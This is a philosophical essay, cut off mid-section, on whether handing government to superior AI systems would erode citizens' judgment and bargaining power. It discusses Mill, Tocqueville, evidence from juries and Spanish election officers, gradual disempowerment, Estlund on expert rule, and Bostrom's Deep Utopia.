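Besides asking the official for reasons, the woman who lost her housing benefit can vote against the minister who approved the fraud detector, join a campaign against it or complain to her member of parliament. Citizens govern themselves when they decide together who rules them and how, and can change this if they dislike the results. For that they need enough competence to notice when something is wrong and argue about what should replace it. They also need influence, meaning that people in power have a reason to listen.

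Suppose that over thirty years a country hands the administration of its benefits, taxes, hospitals and town planning to AI systems because they do this work better than the ministries did. Elections go on as before, and parliament can overrule the systems on anything.

### Mill's good despot

In the nineteenth century people often said that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), calls this a pernicious mistake. For the sake of argument he grants the despot good laws, honest officials and fair taxes. He notes that this is a lot to grant, since the despot would have to know what every branch of government was doing in every district, and has only 24 hours in a day. But he is mainly concerned with what would become of the people. One man of "superhuman mental activity" would govern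 "a mentally passive people".

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people strengthen their judgment by making choices, and here he applies this to public life. The despot's subjects would still use their wits in their own trades and households, and a few scholars and officials would stay well trained. Everyone else would have no reason to think about public affairs, and hardly anyone takes the trouble to think when it will have no effect. Their feelings would narrow too, since people come to care about their country by doing things for it. Mill concludes that a good despot does a civilised people more harm than a bad one, because mild rule saps their energy. He says the Romans lost the spirit under Augustus that they would have needed to rebel against Tiberius.

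Later in the same chapter, *That the Ideally Best Form of Government Is Representative Government*, Mill says that most work is routine and serves the worker's own needs. But a shopkeeper who sits on a jury or holds a parish office has to weigh other people's interests and apply rules meant for the common good, usually beside people with more experience of doing so. Mill calls this a "school of public spirit". He thought it had worked best in ancient Athens, where ordinary citizens sat constantly in courts and assemblies, and that English juries had a similar but much smaller effect.

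Mill supports his history with sweeping contrasts between energetic Europeans and passive "Orientals", which are prejudice rather than evidence. His argument about incentives doesn't depend on them, and it applies to AI administrators at least as well as to a despot. If an AI planning system will choose better bus routes than residents could, few residents will spend their evenings studying them. AI systems could also follow every district at once, which no despot could do. Mill's despot would still have needed thousands of trained officials, but AI administrators might not, in which case the officials would lose their practice in governing too.

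Other premises of Mill's argument don't hold in the imagined country. Mill's subjects commit a crime if they disobey, while its citizens can protest, publish and vote the systems out. Mill did consider a despot who allowed a free press and local self-rule. He thought public opinion would eventually oppose such a ruler, who would then have to crush it or give way. A despot who gave way would, in Mill's view, be a constitutional king. A well-meaning AI system that did not seek power could give way every time, and Mill would then have to say that the people governed themselves. But he assumed that they would form their opinions independently of the ruler. If citizens ask the same systems that planned the bus routes what to think of the routes, the opposition may never form.

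### Tocqueville's guardians

Some twenty years before Mill, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described a danger closer to this one, because it could arise under an elected government. In *Democracy in America*, he predicted that democratic nations would have more to fear from guardians than from tyrants. He imagined a power "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" that would look after people's security, pleasures and business. It would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but it would instead keep them in "perpetual childhood".

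Tocqueville thought people would put up with this because they want both to be led and to stay free. By electing their guardians, they can tell themselves they have both. They leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it. He thought an elected guardian was much better than an unelected one. But he doubted that elections would keep people capable, because those who have given up managing their own affairs gradually lose the ability to think and act for themselves, and then can't choose their rulers well.

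Tocqueville also thought that freedom matters more in small things than in great ones, if people could be sure of having one without the other. Great questions come up rarely and involve few people, while small ones come up every day. Like Bainbridge, he gives a reason to doubt that people could leave the routine work to others and keep only the big decisions. If he is right, citizens who never vote on the local park will be bad at voting on the constitution every ten years.

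Tocqueville described a power that aims to keep people childish. A well-meaning AI system would have no such aim, but people might still stop managing their own affairs because the system manages them better, and the effect on their abilities would be much the same.

### Whether taking part teaches people anything

Mill and Tocqueville both rely on what political scientists call the participation hypothesis, the idea that taking part in one civic activity gives people skills, attitudes and habits that lead them to take part in others. The hypothesis is hard to test because people who volunteer for one activity tend to volunteer for others anyway. Jury service avoids some of this difficulty because courts summon people whether or not they care about politics.

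*Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002) found that jurors in Thurston County, Washington, who reached a verdict in a criminal trial voted more often afterwards than jurors who did not. *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (Gastil, Deess and colleagues, 2008) collected records of 13,237 jurors in eight American counties and found voting histories for 8,614 of them. The comparison group was jurors whose trial began but ended before they could deliberate, for instance because the parties settled.

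The effect was significant only among people who had voted in fewer than half of earlier elections and who served in criminal rather than civil trials. In this group, turnout was 4.3 percentage points higher than in the comparison group after a verdict, and 6.8 points higher after a deadlocked jury. Deadlocked juries deliberated for nine hours on average, while juries that reached a verdict took less than four, which fits the idea that arguing with fellow citizens causes the effect.

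These results are suggestive, but they depend on a lenient statistical test, which looked only for an increase and accepted a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Neither the 4.3-point nor the 6.8-point result would be significant under the more usual two-sided test at 5 per cent. Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, cite a study of seven states that found the same contrast between criminal and civil juries. But the eight counties lie in seven states, so this is probably the same evidence.

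Spain provides a cleaner experiment, because it drafts its election officers by lottery and can prosecute those who don't turn up. They spend a day checking voters' identities and then count the ballots. Artes and Jurado (2023), in *Compulsory civic duty and turnout*, compared 279 people who served in April 2019 with 1,319 who had not been drawn. At the elections in May, the officers were about 8 per cent more likely to report that they had voted. By the November election the difference had vanished, and service never changed people's attitudes to voting and democracy. The study relied on self-reported voting, but the two groups had reported similar turnout for 2016, so the officers were probably not just more inclined to exaggerate.

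Deliberative assemblies require more of people than voting does. In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other national issues. A comparison group only answered surveys. Fishkin and colleagues later reported that a year afterwards the participants still differed from the comparison group in how they intended to vote and how they voted, and attributed this to greater political engagement. Some of the difference may have come from the kind of person who accepts such an invitation. The participants also had moderators, briefing papers and experts to question, which citizens don't normally have.

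All these studies mainly measure whether and how people vote. Mill claimed that public duties teach people to weigh other people's interests, but someone can vote more often without getting better at that. The evidence modestly supports the idea that taking part leads people to take part again, at least for a while. The Spanish result suggests that the effect of a single day's duty wears off within months, which Mill might have expected, since the Athenians he admired served repeatedly. No study shows what happens to a people that has had nothing to decide for decades.

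### Losing the competence to object

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher describes how algocracy, or rule by algorithm, could leave citizens unable to check their government. He focuses on opacity, the worry that people can't follow how a system reaches its decisions, rather than on governments secretly collecting people's data. In his view, a good result doesn't make a public decision legitimate unless the people it affects can also take part in making it and understand the reasons for it. Governments that rely on systems too complex for human reasoning reduce people's ability to do either.

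Danaher considers two responses and is pessimistic about both. People could resist such systems, but they would then give up the better decisions, which also count towards legitimacy. Or they could accommodate the systems, for example by having human reviewers check the results or by giving citizens their own algorithms to monitor the government. But reviewers can't check a system they can't follow, and citizens who rely on their own algorithm have to trust that one instead.

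Albania has tried a small version of algocracy. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. The motive is respectable. But a citizen who suspected an official of favouring a firm could look for a payment or a relative on its board, whereas to contest an award by an AI system she would have to find out how it scores bids and show that the scoring is wrong.

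A citizen doesn't have to understand government decisions alone, because auditors, journalists and opposition parties can help. Danaher's condition therefore seems too strong if it requires every citizen to understand every decision, but more reasonable if it requires enough people to understand enough of them. Lasting AI superiority would make even this weaker condition harder to meet, because the auditors would fall behind the AI too.

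In *The AI Bargain*, Graeff (2026) warns that people who can't meaningfully discuss automated decisions will mostly accept them. But he also mentions cases in which AI helped people take part, including one in Bowling Green, Kentucky. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents went online to propose ideas for the area's future and vote on each other's, and AI tools summarised the results. A small city could hardly have read thousands of proposals without such tools. Still, clicking "agree" on an idea is much easier than settling a conflict between two ideas, as a jury has to do. Whoever writes the summary also influences what the city council thinks residents want.

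### Losing the power to make anyone listen

Citizens could also understand what their government was doing but be unable to affect it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how this might happen without any machine seizing power. Institutions have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work. Votes and laws help, but so does the fact that a firm can't function without workers or a state without soldiers. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose that reason to serve people.

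Firms pay people to work, and people spend their wages on what they want, so firms have a reason to produce it. When AI replaces workers, people lose their wages and with them much of their say over what firms produce. Managers and staff also lose the positions that let them influence what a company does. An economy could then grow quickly while devoting a growing share of its output to things that don't benefit most people.

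Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. People have always written the songs, told the stories and passed on the customs, so a belief that badly harmed everyone who held it had trouble spreading. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and other AI systems select it, ideas could spread because they hold attention or exploit human weaknesses, even if the people who absorb them end up worse off.

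The state needs citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. It therefore has to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, and its soldiers and officials can refuse outrageous orders. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and ran its offices and police with AI could do without its citizens' cooperation. Political scientists have made a similar argument about countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers who don't need to tax their citizens have less reason to answer to them, although researchers dispute how strong this effect is.

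These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them. A government that depends on those companies for revenue will hesitate to regulate them, and media that those companies run can make the arrangement seem natural.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that because officials have different moral outlooks, they correct each other, question instructions and sometimes expose wrongdoing. If the same few AI systems replaced them, a bureaucracy could become less able to resist an extreme government, even one that had come to power legally. A government that depended on a single AI supplier would also be open to blackmail. Schmitz and Bryson don't think this is inevitable, and would let bureaucracies use AI if there are clear lines of human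 accountability up to elected politicians, if staff can verify that the systems work, and if the systems don't weaken the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its ability to keep the state stable in the long run.

How bad this would be depends on what the AI systems pursue. Kulveit and colleagues have in mind systems that serve the goals of companies and states, which may drift away from what is good for people. If the systems instead pursued what is good for people, people could remain healthy and comfortable, but they would still have lost their bargaining power and would depend on the systems keeping that goal.

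### How the two losses combine

Citizens can lose competence without losing influence, or influence without competence.

| | Institutions still need citizens | Institutions no longer need citizens |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizens can judge policy** | They can spot a bad law and force a change | They can spot a bad law, but nobody has to care |
| **Citizens cannot judge policy** | They could force a change, but can't tell which one to demand | They depend entirely on the goodwill of whoever runs things |

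People might have influence without competence if they could stop their country's economy by striking but relied on an AI system to tell them whether they had reason to strike. People have often had competence without influence, as when many women understood politics well long before they could vote. In a country funded by taxes on AI companies, citizens might have the leisure to become extremely well informed, but the government could ignore them.

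Each loss makes the other more likely. As Mill argued, people who can't affect policy have little reason to learn about it. People who can't judge policy, in turn, may not notice when they are giving their influence away. For example, a law that moved taxation from wages to AI companies might be popular because everyone's taxes would fall, and few voters would see that the government now needed them less.

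It therefore matters whether people lose their judgment before their work loses value. A public that still understood politics when its work began to lose value could use its remaining influence to secure legal rights, a share in the companies or control over the police, but one that had already lost its judgment would probably not try.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that Kulveit and colleagues, like others who predict a gradual decline, treat society as passive. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, and they say little about conflict. But people who feel threatened by a technology have often fought it. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička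 expects some groups to depend on AI for their living and defend it, while others organise against it. He also doubts the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions.

He uses "social singularity" to mean a point at which the expectation of powerful AI changes society so much that it redirects the technology. People might restrict AI because they believed the warnings, which would then turn out false. He doesn't claim this will happen. Protesters may lose, and a gradual decline could go on for a long time before anyone revolted.

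Jedlička is right that a prediction ignoring strikes, parties and rebellions leaves out much of how societies change. But most of his historical examples come from a time when employers and governments needed the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need would disappear, and they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt. Resistance would therefore be most likely to succeed early on. People also need a grievance before they will organise. AI companies that put millions out of work would give them one, but a well-meaning administration that paid everyone a good income and kept the hospitals running might never provoke a movement against it.

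Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to specify a mechanism for the decline. Policy myopia is the tendency of governments to deal with visible crises and neglect slow, hidden dangers. Sahoo argues that advanced AI would make this worse in three linked ways:

- AI systems that select information for its power to hold attention make dramatic problems seem the most urgent, and governments move their money accordingly.
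- Each crisis uses up analysts and funds that would have gone into prevention, until institutions no longer have the expertise to plan ahead or to challenge the AI.
- The values that people built into the systems early on stay fixed while people's own values change, and by then nobody is able to revise them.

People would go on voting and passing budgets, but the real decisions would be made elsewhere. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates from any actual government.

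The first step also fits poorly with AI superiority, because a system that governed well would fund flood defences before the flood instead of spending public money on whatever caused the most outrage. The second step fits better, because a government could lose its analysts to a good system as easily as to a bad one. But Sahoo's mechanisms all strengthen each other, and the paper leaves out voters who notice the neglect and an opposition party that campaigns on it, so it doesn't answer Jedlička's complaint.

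### Expertise and the right to rule

If the philosopher David Estlund is right, AI systems would not gain a right to govern just by knowing more than people. His 2008 book *Democratic Authority* argues against epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a country should do. He would still reply to them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks it is a fallacy to infer from their knowledge that they may give orders.

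On Raz's account of authority, by contrast, an adviser that helps people act on their own reasons already has much of what it takes to be an authority. Estlund adds that because governments force people to obey, the justification for their power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. If a country gave extra votes to graduates, for instance, a critic could reasonably suspect that graduates share an unidentified bias that does more harm than their education does good.

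Some of this disagreement might disappear with AI. If a system had predicted hospital demand better than every ministry for twenty years, its public record would make its expertise hard to reasonably deny. But no such record could settle questions of fairness, such as how much the old should pay for the young. Critics could also suspect that its training had given it a hidden bias, as they could with graduates. Estlund's objection is therefore stronger on questions of value than on technical ones.

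Estlund's defence of democracy depends partly on results. He holds that democratic decisions have authority because the procedure is acceptable to all reasonable views and does better than chance at finding good policies. If voters lost so much judgment that a lottery would do as well, this defence would fail, though that wouldn't by itself give the machines a right to rule. Danaher, who modelled the threat of algocracy on Estlund's discussion, sees the same tension between good results and an acceptable procedure.

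Estlund's argument is compatible with citizens voting to let AI systems govern. The systems' authority would then come from the vote, not from their expertise. For the vote to remain the source of that authority, citizens would presumably have to be able to revoke it.

### A veto that nobody knows when to use

The imagined country has kept this power, since parliament can overrule the systems. Suppose the systems adopt 1,000 measures a year and 10 of them are bad. If citizens and their representatives objected to 9 of the bad measures and only 1 in 100 of the good ones, they would block 9 bad measures and about 10 good ones. That could be worthwhile if bad measures do serious damage. If they objected to 60 per cent of the bad measures and 40 per cent of the good ones, which is only a little better than chance, they would block 6 bad measures and 396 good ones. They would then do better not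 to use the veto, and after a few years they would probably stop using it.

Voters don't have to judge every measure in advance, however. John Dewey wrote in 1927 that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. People whose trains are always late can vote against the government without understanding timetables. Voters could keep this kind of control even after losing a good deal of skill. It works less well when a decision harms only a few people, such as claimants whom the system wrongly accuses of fraud, or when the harm takes decades to appear. Voters who know that a policy hurts them also can't tell from that alone whether an alternative would be better, and if the systems really are superior, it usually wouldn't be.

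A veto also requires a workable alternative. If nobody knows how to run benefits without the AI system, parliament can switch it off only by leaving people with no money. Installing a rival AI system and comparing the two might reveal mistakes, but somebody would still have to decide which was right when they disagreed.

A veto can preserve self-government in law after people have lost the ability to use the veto well. The legal right still has some value, because people can try to rebuild that ability without first winning a revolution, and because the systems govern with the citizens' permission. Mill said that the subjects of an indulgent despot could never forget that they held their freedom on sufferance. It is clearly better for the administrators to be the ones who need permission, though the advantage is small if citizens would never know when to withdraw their permission.

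Citizens could keep in practice by serving on juries, assemblies and local boards with real powers, as Mill and Tocqueville recommended, but countries would need to provide many more opportunities to serve than they do now. Spain drafts about 180,000 election officers for a general election, or 0.7 per cent of voters under 65. At that rate, the average person would serve once in about 140 general elections. The measured effect of serving was gone in seven months.

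The country could also let some districts run their own services without the systems, each for several years in turn. People there would learn what it takes to run a hospital or a benefits office. The rest of the country could compare the results and would always have some staff who knew the work. But those districts would make more mistakes, as the transplant committee would if it kept some files for itself.

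## Whether the loss would matter if decisions improved

Nearly every way of having people continue to make real decisions, such as letting some districts run their hospitals without AI, leads to more mistakes. If better decisions are available, people who want to go on deciding for others owe those others a reason for doing so.

### The price of keeping decisions

Suppose a health service makes 1,000 grave decisions a year, each with a correct answer. As in the transplant example, people decide correctly 80 per cent of the time and the AI system 95 per cent. People would get 200 decisions wrong and the system 50, so leaving the decisions to people would result in 150 more errors a year. Patients suffer from these errors, while the doctors and officials who make them do not. For example, a patient who could have lived for twenty years with a new liver dies without one.

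If people and the system make their errors independently, 190 patients a year would get the right decision only from the system, and 40 would get it only from people. Handing the decisions to the system would therefore harm those 40. But before the decisions are made, nobody can tell who they will be, so each patient has reason to prefer the system. The exception would be patients the system was known to misjudge, such as those with some rare disorder, and the health service could leave their cases to people.

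If an AI made fewer errors than a transplant committee, the committee's members could hardly defend their extra errors by saying that deciding makes them wiser. Similarly, nobody would let a dangerous driver keep her licence because driving had taught her patience.

Members can stay in practice with far fewer errors by working through old files, or by voting on new ones and then following the adviser. The 150 errors come from letting the members' own verdicts take effect, so anyone willing to accept those errors needs a reason besides keeping people in practice.

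### Deference as a duty

Brendan McCord sets out four arguments someone might give for a duty to defer to AI in *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, an August 2025 essay from the Cosmos Institute. The title comes from a joke about "Claude Boys", teenagers who supposedly spent all day asking the AI assistant Claude what to do. Hundreds of people then played the part online, some apparently in earnest.

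The first argument is that people neglect scale. They care more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of statistical ones, and they discount the future. A system that could better identify which actions do the most good, including for people not yet born, might save so many lives that personal autonomy would look unimportant by comparison. The second argument is that people are morally confused. Their intuitions evolved in small groups, and the philosopher Will MacAskill thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like. If a system could handle that uncertainty better than people can, ignoring its advice would resemble negligence.

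The other two arguments are more familiar. The first is that people fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change and pandemics, and a system that steered everyone's choices could make them cooperate, as Hobbes wanted a sovereign to do. The second is that people fail to get what they want, for example because they drink too much or fall in love with the wrong person. If they report being happier when an algorithm helps them choose, a utilitarian may regard their attachment to choosing for themselves as one more bias.

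McCord doesn't endorse these four arguments. He thinks they treat a good life as a set of outcomes, when it is a practice of "self-authorship" in which people develop by choosing, struggling and making mistakes. He also objects to the second argument on its own premise: if nobody knows what the best futures look like, nobody can be confident that maximising expected value is the right rule to give the system.

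Self-authorship is a good reply to the fourth argument, which concerns a person's own life, but a poor one to the first three, which concern the harm people's bad decisions do to others. A committee's self-authorship would do little to console the family of a patient who died because of its decision. The point about expected value is a good objection to giving a system one fixed rule, but a system with lasting superiority would also be better than people at choosing between rules, or at acting sensibly while unsure which is right.

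The four arguments also support something narrower than a general duty to follow the system. The need to coordinate is a reason to follow it on vaccination or traffic, where one person's choice affects everyone, but not to ask it whom to marry. According to the fourth argument, a person who ignores good advice about her own life is foolish, but it is unclear to whom she would owe a duty to be wiser.

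### Unmissed skills and unequal burdens

Someone who favours handing decisions to AI can add that people often lose skills and seldom mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king warns that writing will make people forgetful. He was probably right that readers would memorise less, but hardly anyone would give up writing in exchange for the ability to recite Homer from memory.

However, people may not miss a skill because they can't see what they have lost. Ferdman made this point about people who have only ever used a capacity in a shallow way. Mill's *Utilitarianism* suggests comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. Here, those would be people who learned to judge and delegated later, but their upbringing also affects their preferences. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wonders whether his generation's dislike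 of AI companions is just a hang-up that younger people won't share. He says it is really hard to form an opinion on such things that reflects more than one's own upbringing and personality. Regret among older people or contentment among younger people would therefore prove little about whether the loss matters.

Hard decisions can make people more mature, as many believe, but they can also damage them. A twelve-year-old girl who has to run the household because her mother is ill may grow up unusually responsible, but she may also leave school without qualifications. A doctor who had to choose which of two patients got the last intensive care bed may become a better doctor, or she may leave medicine.

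The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that women do about three quarters of the world's unpaid care work. If looking after sick relatives is how people become mature, then the chance to mature has depended on sex, poverty and bad luck. Nobody would keep a disease going so that daughters could learn from nursing their fathers. The growth that some people gain from hardship is worth seeking in gentler ways, but it hardly justifies refusing a machine that would remove the hardship.

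Some people also get more chances than others to exercise judgment at work. A surgeon or a judge gets many, while a warehouse worker who already follows a scanner's instructions gets very few. Handing decisions to AI would take more from the surgeon than from the warehouse worker, who might well have more room for judgment if he no longer had to spend forty hours a week in the warehouse. Most writers who worry about the loss have jobs that involve a lot of judgment, as the surgeon's does.

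### Depending on other people

Nobody decides entirely alone. In *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, Boyd describes people as "rational and dependent animals" who achieve autonomy through their relationships. Philosophers call this a relational account of autonomy. On such accounts, a person learns to run her own life because parents, teachers and friends take her seriously, and she continues to need that from some of them.

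Disability scholars have criticized the idea that adults are people who manage without help, because it has excluded many disabled people from adulthood. Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter has a severe cognitive disability, argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that dependency is a normal part of human life and that people's equal worth can't depend on their ability to reason or be self-sufficient. If she is right, a generation that judged badly without AI would be worth as much as one that judged well.

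The independent living movement, which grew up around disabled students in Berkeley, California, in the 1960s and 1970s, redefined independence as control over one's own life. Suppose a man can dress himself in two hours but is then too tired to go out. With an assistant's help, he is ready in fifteen minutes and goes to work. The movement would say that the assistant makes him more independent, because he decides what to do with his day. By the same standard, a woman who can't follow a letter from the tax office and has an AI system explain it to her has gained control over her affairs, even though she reads no better on her own than before.

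Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis extended this idea to thinking. In a 2009 paper, they compared a prosthetic leg to a trustee who helps someone with a cognitive disability work out what she wants. The trustee does some of the thinking, but the resulting idea of a good life is still hers. An AI adviser could help in the same way.

These accounts refute the claim that relying on a machine makes someone less of an adult, but they don't show that every kind of dependence is harmless. The man in the example tells his assistant what to do. If the assistant decided each morning where he should go, the movement would object however good the decisions were, because disabled people have spent decades resisting well-meaning professionals who thought they knew what was best for them. A relational account can also be a reason for concern about AI, as it is for Boyd. If people become capable through relationships,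 it matters whether a relationship develops their abilities, and a teacher who did a pupil's thinking for ten years would not have made him more capable.

### If the systems might fail

People also have practical reasons to mind losing their judgment. They may need it to notice that a system has gone wrong, or to carry on if the system stops working.

Suppose the health service leaves one in ten of its 1,000 yearly decisions to people and also trains them on old files, which keeps them right 80 per cent of the time. This causes 15 more errors a year than leaving every decision to the system. If the system then broke down for a year, these people would get 200 decisions wrong, whereas people who had never practised might get 500 wrong, no better than tossing a coin. Keeping people in practice would therefore prevent 300 errors in that year, the same number it causes over twenty years. On these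 rough figures, it reduces errors overall if such a breakdown is likely more than once in twenty years. Training on old files alone would cause fewer errors while the system is working and might prepare people nearly as well.

If AI superiority lasted, there would be no breakdown, and the 15 errors a year would achieve nothing. So the argument from failure depends on doubting that the superiority would last. That doubt is reasonable because people would know of the system's superiority and good intentions only from its record, and thirty good years can't rule out a bad year after them.

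### What the systems should aim at

People might also need judgment to tell AI systems what to aim for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how anyone could instruct a machine that understood far more than they did. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, according to the ants' idea of what is important, and tells the story in seven short memoirs by these humans.

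In the first memoir, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, and the ant colonies die of an epidemic. In the second, the humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on enormous farms and drop them next to ant colonies. Later memoirs describe humans who understand the fungus killing the ants but are allowed only to pass on information, or only to take actions that ants would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony.

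The humans in the sixth memoir protect the ants extremely well. They have laboratories all over Mars, use other planets and are planning how to save the Earth from the ageing sun. But the Ant Hill is sacred, so the ants stay on Earth in hills that nobody may alter. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might at some level have liked to live on other planets, even if their hills had to change a little. In the seventh memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The Council has engineers prepare to send some ants away at nearly the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such options would have to be different from actual ants.

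He writes about how to direct a superintelligent AI and doesn't discuss what guardianship does to the people under it. But his last two memoirs suggest two ways a kind guardian could limit its wards. It could protect whatever they value now, which may stop them from becoming something they would have been glad to be. Or it could guess what they would value if they understood more, which would mean choosing for them what they will become.

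Unlike ants, people can ask what a proposal would mean for them, try it for a few years and change their minds. A guardian could learn a lot from listening to them. But people can do this only if they can still judge proposals, and a population that had never learned to would be more like the ants. If AI superiority lasts, this is a stronger reason to keep human judgment than the fear of breakdowns. A system might predict better than anyone what people would want after thinking about a proposal, but if they never think about it, nobody will know whether the prediction was right.

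The reason would be weaker if some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants. Conitzer points out that people might then be happier to leave decisions to a superintelligence, since it would be more likely than they are to discover what is right. He also asks whether they would accept the result if it turned out to be right for humanity to die out gradually and for lizards to fill the universe.

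### Authorship and achievement

Other reasons to mind the loss, such as McCord's self-authorship, don't depend on bad results. Even if an adviser is always right, its choice isn't mine. But like Raz's exception, self-authorship applies mainly to choices that shape a person's own life, and the transplant committee can't claim authorship of a patient's life.

Laws are a harder case, because a country that makes its own laws is in a sense deciding about its own life, which is partly why Mill thought a good despot would be bad for his subjects. But a majority that votes for a worse pension system in order to decide for itself also makes life worse for the people who voted against it. Cosmos Institute's essay adds that if too many people follow one decision rule, they stop trying different things, and their society may adapt badly when conditions change. A superior system could recommend experiments,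 but people would then be carrying out its experiments instead of their own.

Achievement is another value that an adviser can't supply. When the Go champion Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo, he said that even as number one he would not be at the top. Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation creates "achievement gaps", which leave nobody to praise for a good outcome. These are the reverse of responsibility gaps.

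How great an achievement is depends, on their account, on four things:

- how valuable the result is
- how far the person brought it about, other than by luck
- how much effort, time or training she put into it
- how freely she did it

Danaher and Nyholm think automation mostly damages the first three. A worker who picks parcels along a route that an algorithm planned contributes less than the person who used to plan the route, and the work takes less thought. Similarly, if the committee approves the adviser's recommendation and the patient does well, the members have little to be proud of.

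Tigard denies that responsibility gaps exist, and he also rejects their counterpart, achievement gaps. In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* he accepts that automation threatens people's achievements at work, but argues that the supposed "gap" rests on conceptual ambiguities and is much less worrying than the threat itself. Whether or not we call the loss a gap, the committee's members would have less to be proud of.

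Danaher and Nyholm's account makes achievement a weak reason for the committee to keep deciding. They say that people can't earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Refusing a better adviser's help makes the task harder and the result worse. By contrast, they regard Sedol's victories as neither good nor bad for the world but still worthy of praise, because they displayed his excellence as a player. Achievement is therefore a better reason for keeping games like Go among Yudkowsky's reserved domains. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that the ultimate solution may be to look for achievement outside work.

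### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would have to live for if everything went well and nobody needed their efforts for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's review, also called *Deep Utopia* (2024), the book distinguishes two forms of this problem. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people can still learn Italian or get fit, because nobody can do these things for them. Bostrom thinks a culture that taught people to use their leisure well would largely solve this form of the problem. In deep redundancy, even these efforts are pointless, because tiny robots could exercise a person's body while she slept and an AI system could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Italian.

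Persistent AI superiority, as defined here, falls between the two. Machines make the better decisions, but anyone who wants good judgment still has to acquire it through practice. Under deep redundancy, a machine could install it. People would then keep their capacity for judgment without practice, and the problem would be that they had no use for it. Installing judgment this way may be a long way off. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom says that a machine would have to read and alter millions, billions or trillions of connections in someone's brain without changing her personality too much. Until a mature superintelligence can do this, he says, the best methods are the old ones, such as reading, thinking and talking.

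Bostrom compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. In Clearer Thinking's interview, he suggests several replacements. People could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into eighteen holes with a club instead of carrying it there. They could also give each other purposes. If a woman wants her brother himself to speak at her wedding, and he cares about what she wants, no machine can do it for him. Some traditions also survive only if people keep them up in person. Bostrom also thinks people overlook "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors, while they have more urgent needs.

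Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, finds some of these arrangements gimmicky, such as one person's promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest. He also doubts that sport would stay exciting if a computer could calculate from an athlete's genes and training exactly how much he could lift. He prefers an idea that Bostrom only mentions, zones where nobody is rescued and people can really die. Someone would have to decide whether a climber lying in a crevasse may change her mind and call for help, so Alexander thinks politics might remain a source of meaning.

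People may still object that a life in which they aren't needed has no meaning. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires a person to produce something of value, which people in deep utopia could no longer do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be virtuous and to love and appreciate what is good, and develops a theory on which that can be enough for a meaningful life. He also argues that the pleasure and beauty of such lives might make up for any meaning they lacked.

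Hammerton finds Bostrom's discussion fascinating but incomplete. Bostrom suggests that rich experiences could compensate for lost meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, so we can't tell whether the exchange would be worthwhile. He shows that at least one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. He also opens the book by saying that humanity may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, but never returns to the point.

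Opponents of handing decisions to AI also lack an account of how to weigh these considerations, so they can't say how many of the 150 errors a year a given amount of authorship or achievement would justify. Some comparisons are still easy. Nobody should let a stranger die so that a committee member can feel needed, but a person might reasonably choose a slightly worse holiday because she planned it herself.

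### Being someone others can ask

Lasting AI superiority could also change how people treat one another. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can take towards other people. In the participant attitude, we resent people if they treat us badly, thank them if they treat us well and expect them to explain themselves. In the objective attitude, we see them as people to manage, treat or train, as a psychiatrist may see a patient. Strawson thought we can take the objective attitude towards anyone for a while, but could hardly live with others that way all the time.

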